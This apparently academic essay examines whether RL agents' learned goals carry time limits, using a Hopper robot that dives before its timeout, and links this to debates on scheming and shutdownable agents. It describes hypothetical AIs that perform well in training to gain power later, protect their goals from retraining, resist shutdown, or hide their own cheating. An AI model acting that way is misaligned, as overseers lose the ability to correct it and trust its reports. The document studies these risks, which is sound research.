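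The first run leaves the clock as it was in training up to step 300, then holds it at the reading for one step left. If robots fall in about 1 in 100 episodes during an ordinary 20-step stretch but in 60 around step 300, the timing is not an accident. The other runs each change one thing:

| Test | Follows the visible clock | Infers the time | Has no clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed until step 300 | Dives near step 280 | Dives near step 280 | No dive |
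| Clock frozen at "all time left" | No dive | Dives near step 280 | No dive |
| Clock jumps to 20 steps left at step 150 | Dives near step 150 | Dives near step 280 | No dive |
| T = 600, clock counts steps left | Dives near step 580 | Dives near step 280 | No dive |
| Memory cleared at step 150 | Dives near step 280 | Dives near step 430 if the memory counts steps | No dive |
| Robot starts further down the track | Dives near step 280 | Dives earlier if it relies on distance | No dive |

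The three clock tests apply only if the robot has a clock input, and the memory test only if it has a memory. Clearing the memory may also upset the robot's gait, so the designer should clear it at several different steps. If the robot counts from the last reset, clearing the memory at step 100 should move the dive to about step 380, and clearing it at step 150 should move the dive to about step 430. A stumble caused by the clearing would come soon after each clearing.

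If a robot without a clock input still dives near step 280, the designer can use the simulator to find the cue more directly. The designer saves the robot's full physical state at step 270, including its position, and starts a new episode from that state with an empty memory. A dive about ten steps later suggests that the cue is in the robot's position or posture. If the robot walks on for another 280 steps, it was probably using its memory to keep time.

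Real results may not fit neatly into one column. If a robot uses both its clock and the distance it has covered, shifting the clock might move the dive only part of the way or make it less frequent. In a time-aware robot, the critic's estimate may also fall as step 300 approaches while the gait stays the same, which means that the critic has learned the deadline but the policy does not act on it. Before concluding that the policy ignores the clock, the designer should check that a dive would earn this robot more reward than walking normally to the end.

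## What the results show about learned objectives

The tests from the last section can show that a robot uses its clock to time its dive, but that doesn't settle whether the robot has an objective in which distance stops counting at step 300. That depends on what "objective" means, because a time limit can be present in one part of a trained agent and missing from another.

### Four places to look for a time limit

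The temporal parameter of an objective sets how late an outcome can occur and still count. In a reinforcement learning agent, it could belong to the return, the value function, the policy or a goal. The designer chooses the return, so its temporal parameter is visible in the code. A goal is an outcome that the agent could be said to pursue. It would be good evidence of a goal if the agent found new ways to reach the same outcome when its usual ones stopped working.

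The experiments in earlier sections cover the first three:

| Agent | Return | Value function | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with a clock, T = 300 | Stops at the timeout | Can fall as time runs out, as on InvertedPendulum | Dives just before the timeout |
| Hopper without a clock | Stops at the timeout | One estimate per pose | Same behavior at every time |
| Hopper with partial-episode bootstrapping | Continues past the timeout | One estimate per pose | Keeps hopping |
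| LunarLander agent with 64 horizons | Covers the next 64 steps, wherever the agent is | One estimate per horizon | Never acts on a deadline |

Nobody measured the agents' goals, so the table has no column for them. Pardo and colleagues reported returns, plotted some of the values and described the behavior, which was enough for their purpose.

The entries in different columns don't have to match. In the Last Moment problem with γ below one half, the return counts rewards only up to T and the correct values change with the remaining time, but the best policy is to jump immediately however much time is left. Someone who watched only that agent's behavior couldn't tell that it had a time limit.

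### Three readings of the dive

Hopper's dive looks like the clearest sign of a time limit in a learned goal. There are at least three ways to explain it:

- **Bounded goal.** The robot wants to cover distance up to step 300 and is indifferent to distance after that.
- **Unlimited goal.** The robot wants to cover as much distance as it ever can, and uses the clock to predict when its chances will end.
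- **Reflex.** Training has attached a lunge to low clock readings, and the robot isn't pursuing distance at all.

All three robots fit the training data because they would behave identically in every situation that came up in training, and so earn identical rewards. No training episode continued past step 300, so diving is the best choice under either the bounded or the unlimited goal. A reflex works equally well, because PPO reinforces a dive that earns reward with 20 steps left, whatever the network represents internally.

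The two goals come apart only if the robot expects that the episode might continue. Take the dive from the earlier example, which gains as much reward as five steps of hopping and ends in a fall at the timeout. Suppose there is a probability q that the episode will continue for another 300 steps. With the unlimited goal, the dive is worthwhile only if

$$5 > 300\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q < \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

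With the bounded goal, q makes no difference. In training q was zero, so the robot's behavior could not show which goal it had.

Letting the episode run on without warning doesn't reveal which goal each robot learned. All three robots dive near step 280 and fall, because none of them had any reason to expect more time. Removing the rule that ends an episode after a fall would give the robot with the unlimited goal a reason to get up, but not the one with the bounded goal. However, Hopper never learned to get up, because its training episodes ended when it fell, so a robot that lay still might just lack the skill.

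Better tests would give the robot a choice:

| Situation | Bounded goal | Unlimited goal | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode continues without warning | Dives and falls | Dives and falls | Dives and falls |
| At step 250, a reliable warning that the episode will last 600 steps, with the clock unchanged | Dives near step 280 | Keeps hopping | Dives near step 280 |
| A low wall ahead that would stop a dive but not a hop | Hops over it | Hops over it | Dives into it |
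| A chance to postpone the timeout, at a small cost in distance before step 300 | Declines | Accepts | No clear prediction |

Hopper could not take most of these tests. It senses only its own joints and body, plus the clock, so it cannot receive a warning or see a wall. The clock is its only information about the future. If the designer changes the clock, the limit of a bounded goal and the expectations behind an unlimited goal shift by the same amount. There may be no fact about which of the two goals such a simple agent has.

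*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) contains a formula that shows where the ambiguity comes from. It models how a person might choose between two unfinished sequences of events, by comparing

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

for each of them. The sum is the reward so far, and V is the value of the state in which the sequence breaks off. For a robot that chooses between diving and hopping up to step 300, the dive wins if V is zero for both final states. But V could be zero because the robot doesn't care what happens later, or because it does care and expects nothing to happen. Knowing V does not reveal which.

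The three explanations fit equally well, but they may not be equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes a similar step in an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behavior in training. Under that assumption, one could keep adding goals that stop at step 301, step 302 and so on, until the agent had almost no chance of learning a goal that stops at exactly 300. Thorstad objects that trained models learn general features and apply them to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

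The likely explanation depends on what is easy for the network to learn. For Hopper, that is probably the reflex, because the policy network can turn a pose and a clock reading into joint movements without representing distance or the future. PPO's critic does predict future reward, but the robot doesn't use it to choose actions.

### Why timeless behavior proves little

The Hopper without a clock did not dive, but this doesn't show that it had a goal with no time limit. It couldn't tell step 10 from step 290, so no amount of training could have made it dive only at the end. Its return also stopped at the timeout, exactly as it did for the robot that dived.

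Partial-episode bootstrapping also produces timeless behavior, but because the return it trains on has no time limit. An agent trained this way can have the same experience as one whose timeouts count as endings, and only the update at the timeout differs. Short training episodes therefore don't guarantee an objective that covers only a short period.

The robot learns to dive only if its input includes a clock and its return stops at T. With bootstrapping, a robot that falls loses all the reward that the critic predicts after the timeout, so it has no incentive to dive even with a clock.

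### Do goals lack time limits by default?

Whether learned goals contain time limits matters for a debate about scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes as an AI performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes later than those that training rewards or punishes. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods.

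This definition depends on what counts as an episode. Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimize the consequences of its actions. This period may differ from what the designers call an episode. If they call each game of chess an episode but the training process selects for results across many games, the incentivized episode is longer than one game. It can't be longer than the training run, because events after training can't influence the updates.

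Carlsmith argues that we might expect models to learn beyond-episode goals because goals have no time limits by default, and restricting a goal to what happens before a certain point takes extra work. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem, a natural goal for it to learn is "solve this problem", which doesn't expire when the training episode ends. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might likewise learn the goal of getting gold coins over all time. Until it learns that other episodes exist, this goal could work just as well as one limited to coins in the current episode.

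Under the unlimited-goal reading of its dive, Hopper resembles some people who discount the far future only because it is uncertain or hard to influence, not because they think it matters less.

The robot experiments support one part of this argument. A robot whose goal counts only the first 200 steps dives near step 180, falls, and loses about 100 steps of reward, so training discourages that goal. If the goal counts 300 steps, 400 steps or infinitely many, the robot dives near step 280, provided it correctly expects the episode to end at step 300. Hopper's rewards therefore discourage goals that stop before the time limit, but they don't favor a goal that stops exactly at the limit over one that extends past it.

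This claim is weaker than saying that goals are unlimited by default, because the lack of a ceiling leaves τ undetermined. Other factors must determine τ, such as which goals are simplest for the network to represent or what the network learned before this training began.

Carlsmith also notes that a model may measure time in its own units, such as simulated steps or tokens, while the incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time. A model might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks without learning how long 100 clicks take. Hopper's limit is clearly counted in simulated steps. If someone paused the simulator for a week after step 290, the robot would still dive at the same step. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal has to stop at some point in calendar time to stay within the episode.

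It could also produce goals that end too soon. The last section described how a robot whose clock shows the fraction of time left would dive too early in a longer episode. A limit in one unit doesn't translate reliably into another, so a goal can end too late as well as too soon.

### Training can punish a goal that looks too far ahead

Carlsmith also gives the main reason to doubt the argument. Training doesn't directly reward beyond-episode goals, and it punishes them whenever they lead the model to give up reward now for something later. For example, the maths model might spend its five minutes writing to ask the world to work on the problem over the next century, because it calculates that this makes a solution more likely. It would then get a low reward for failing to solve the problem itself.

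Designers can create such conflicts on purpose. They could offer the coin-collecting model a choice between a few coins now and many coins after the episode, and train against the choice to wait. These offers would supply the missing upper limit on τ. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might take the few coins now to keep training from changing its goal.

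The Hopper robot never faced a trade-off like this, because every episode starts from a fresh reset and nothing it does before step 300 can help it afterwards. Training did penalize one far-sighted behavior, staying upright at the end in case the episode continued. But the robot could learn to stop doing this without its goal changing, by learning that episodes never continue past that step. So penalizing far-sighted behavior isn't guaranteed to produce a short-sighted goal.

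A goal can also be bounded in practice without referring to time. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to a user to be honest. Once it has answered, later events can't change how honest the answer was, so the model has no reason to care about them. The 64-horizon LunarLander agent is a different example. It has no deadline, but it would never give up anything for a reward 65 steps away.

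Beyond-episode goals could also arise later, after training has produced a mixture of habits and impulses. Some researchers expect that capable models will eventually reflect on what they want and settle on something more systematic, which might turn a vague liking for gold coins into a wish for as many as possible, forever. Carlsmith is cautious about this because plenty of people never reflect this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

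Training itself might also lengthen the horizon of a model's goal, because a scheming model would score better than the current one. But gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, works in small steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Carlsmith doubts that extending a model's curiosity slightly further into the future would make it scheme, so it's unclear why the first steps would improve the reward. Hopper is a small example of the same problem, since moving τ from 300 to 310 changes neither its behavior nor its reward.

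### Do agents learn to notice the end of an episode?

A participant in an online discussion of AI training argued that episode boundaries should have little effect on a model. If training gives no feedback on how the model behaves across episodes, it would no more teach the model to respond to the boundaries than to any random detail of its input. A goal learned within episodes would then carry over from one episode to the next.

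Agents can learn to respond strongly to the approaching end of an episode without feedback across episodes. The time-aware Hopper learned to dive near the end because doing so earned more reward within the episode. The agents in Queue of Cars likewise started overtaking as time ran short.

The argument's predictions are more accurate when the boundary doesn't affect reward. In the thinking-time experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent whose thinking took no time in training learned to ignore a deadline it could see, as the argument predicts.

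Even then, the prediction isn't certain. The larger LSTM agents in the cooking tasks learned the cooking time, although they didn't need it to earn the reward.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. The Hopper agent responds to the end of an episode because of the reward it can gain before then. None of these experiments shows an agent learning to be indifferent to what happens afterward.

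### Short-sighted learners that help their future selves

The opposite case is an agent whose return covers almost no time at all, but whose behavior benefits it later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice:

| Choice in the last round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
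|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so only the current reward counted and the agent should defect every time.

A simple policy-gradient learner did not cooperate. Adding population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth, changed the results. Cooperating improved a learner's later rounds, so learners that happened to cooperate scored higher at selection and were copied. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

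Q-learning agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without any such selection. The cause is state aliasing, which a hidden time limit also creates. The agent had no input, so it couldn't tell whether it had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

The rewards suggest why cooperation persists. While the agent mostly cooperates, its estimate for cooperating stays near 0. Now and then it defects at random, usually earns 0.5, and raises its estimate for defecting. Eventually defecting looks better and the agent switches. But each defection now follows another and earns −0.5, so its estimate for defecting soon drops and the agent goes back to cooperating.

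This agent gives up reward in the current round and gains from that in the next, as a far-sighted agent would. But it has only two numbers, both averages of immediate rewards, which gives little reason to say that it cares about its future. Carlsmith counts each round as an episode and uses the experiment to warn that incentives may extend beyond what designers call an episode.

Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different one. With small populations and very frequent selection, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The fix did not work in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

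### Agents that can postpone their own deadline

None of the robots could change its time limit. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) let their agents do so because they wanted agents that would not resist being shut down. The agents collect coins in small gridworlds, each with a button that delays shutdown, and can see how many steps remain until shutdown.

In one example, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets an extra step and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent rewarded for coins should always press the button. Cullen and colleagues instead wanted an agent that chooses at random between the short run and the long one, then collects the most valuable coin it can reach in the time it has.

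To train this, they put the agent through the same grid many times in a row and reduced its reward for repeating itself. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the coin worth 2 in a short run give the same reward as the coin worth 4 in a long one.

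With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the best coin gives a reward of 1 on the first run. If the agent chose the long run first, the best coin on the second run gives 0.95 for choosing long again and 1.05 for switching to short. If it chooses the long run 32 times in a row, the best coin on the last run gives about 0.19. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths, and its best policy is to choose each with probability one half.

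Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly an agent divides its choices among the available lengths. With two lengths, the scale runs from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). In unseen grids, the PPO agents scored 0.75, equivalent to a steady 79–21 split, and collected 74% of the coin value available in the time they had chosen. That was 11% better than agents trained on coins alone. They suspect that the randomness helped prevent overfitting. A language model that chose from written options scored 0.96 for evenness and collected everything available.

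These results measure the agent's policy. Cullen and colleagues define a preference by what the agent reliably chooses, so an agent that picks at random has no preference by definition. Still, the design raises a possibility that the three readings of Hopper's dive didn't cover. An agent might use all the time it expects to have, place no limit on when outcomes count, and still not try to get more time. It would turn down the chance to postpone the timeout, just like an agent with a bounded goal. The test can therefore show that an agent seeks more time, but a refusal doesn't prove that its goal has a time limit.

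According to an account of a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an agent with the right preferences should, under some further conditions, never pay to make a longer or shorter run more likely. Cullen and colleagues tested this with language models in a setting unlike their training. After training, the average probability of paying to influence the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was Qwen's most likely choice fell from 59% to 1%. These are large changes, but both models were still some way from never paying.

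Thorstad argues that this kind of training makes agents less useful. With coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 3 on average when it could have had 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would average 51 and still get a perfect score, because the score is relative only to what it could have collected in the time it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They avoid counting total coins because an agent that maximized that total would always press the button.

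### Language models that consider what comes after

Unlike all these agents, language models can think about later episodes. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found examples while reading transcripts from routine behavior tests at the safety organization Apollo Research. The model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training data and so shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The test environments did not mention training or future models.

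This is the most direct evidence so far that a trained model can give weight to outcomes beyond the episode. The evidence is limited because the reasoning appeared only occasionally, and because a model can consider a future effect without having a lasting goal that depends on it. In these examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman are concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them.

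Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to score well during reinforcement learning. If so, training that rewarded only results within each episode led a model to reason about what lies beyond the episode. The Hopper agent could not have done this, because it had no way to represent another episode.

How often this leads to a beyond-episode goal is a matter of opinion. For near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, one tentative estimate from 2026 gives a 55% chance that such a model cares only about reward in the current episode. It gives a 20% chance that the model also wants reward in other episodes but does nothing to protect that motive from training, and a 25% chance that it has the same motive and protects it by behaving well until training is over.

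The reasoning behind these numbers depends on which reward a model considers its own. Text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name, so a model may come to think of all its copies as itself and want reward for all of them. Training would penalize this if episodes affected each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, can earn reward by honestly reporting what it did. A model that cared about reward in all its episodes might hide the cheating so that it could keep cheating the same way, and would then miss the reward for reporting it. Most training episodes are currently too isolated for such conflicts to arise often.

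That fits the Hopper result, which puts a lower limit on τ but no upper limit, since isolated episodes don't set one. But the percentages are degrees of belief that no experiment has measured, and they apply only to models that seek reward.

### What carries over from small robots

Some results about control agents depend only on inputs and update rules, so they should hold for networks of any size. An agent can't act differently in two situations that look identical to it. A critic that bootstraps at a timeout learns value estimates that include reward after the timeout. And if nothing an agent does before an ending affects what happens afterwards, we can't tell from its rewards whether its objective includes what happens afterwards.

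Unlike a Hopper agent without a clock, a language model could in principle always work out how much of its budget it has used, because its input grows with every token it writes and no two moments in the same answer look identical. Timeless behavior in a language model would therefore be stronger evidence about its learned objective than the same behavior in the Hopper. It would still be weak evidence, because models can fail to track time that they could have estimated, as the GPT-5.1 negotiators did.

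The comparison with bootstrapping is even weaker. Popular methods for training language models have no critic, and neither of their ways of handling a cut-off answer resembles a robot learning to value the steps after a timeout. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, cites Pardo and colleagues for the point that treating a time limit as a true ending biases learning. That claim is about value estimates, and it can be correct even if the bias has no effect on goals.

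The largest difference between the Hopper agent and a language model is what each has learned before reinforcement learning starts. The Hopper agent began with random weights and learned about time only from 300-step episodes. A language model has already been trained on text about deadlines, careers, future generations and the training of AI systems. If rewards don't determine the temporal parameter, that earlier training could, but experiments on robots that start with random weights can't show in which direction it would push the parameter.

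Experiments on language models could test whether training under a limit teaches a model to disregard outcomes after that limit. Li and colleagues trained a model to answer within a visible token budget. An experiment could offer that model Carlsmith's trade, a worse answer now in exchange for a better result after the budget runs out, and compare its choices with those of the version that was not trained to follow the budget. The comparison would not depend on a physical skill such as getting up after a fall.

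It would also help to know which part of training produces a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could apply it to reasoning like GLM-5.3's to check whether such reasoning spreads because it raises reward within the episode or for some other reason.
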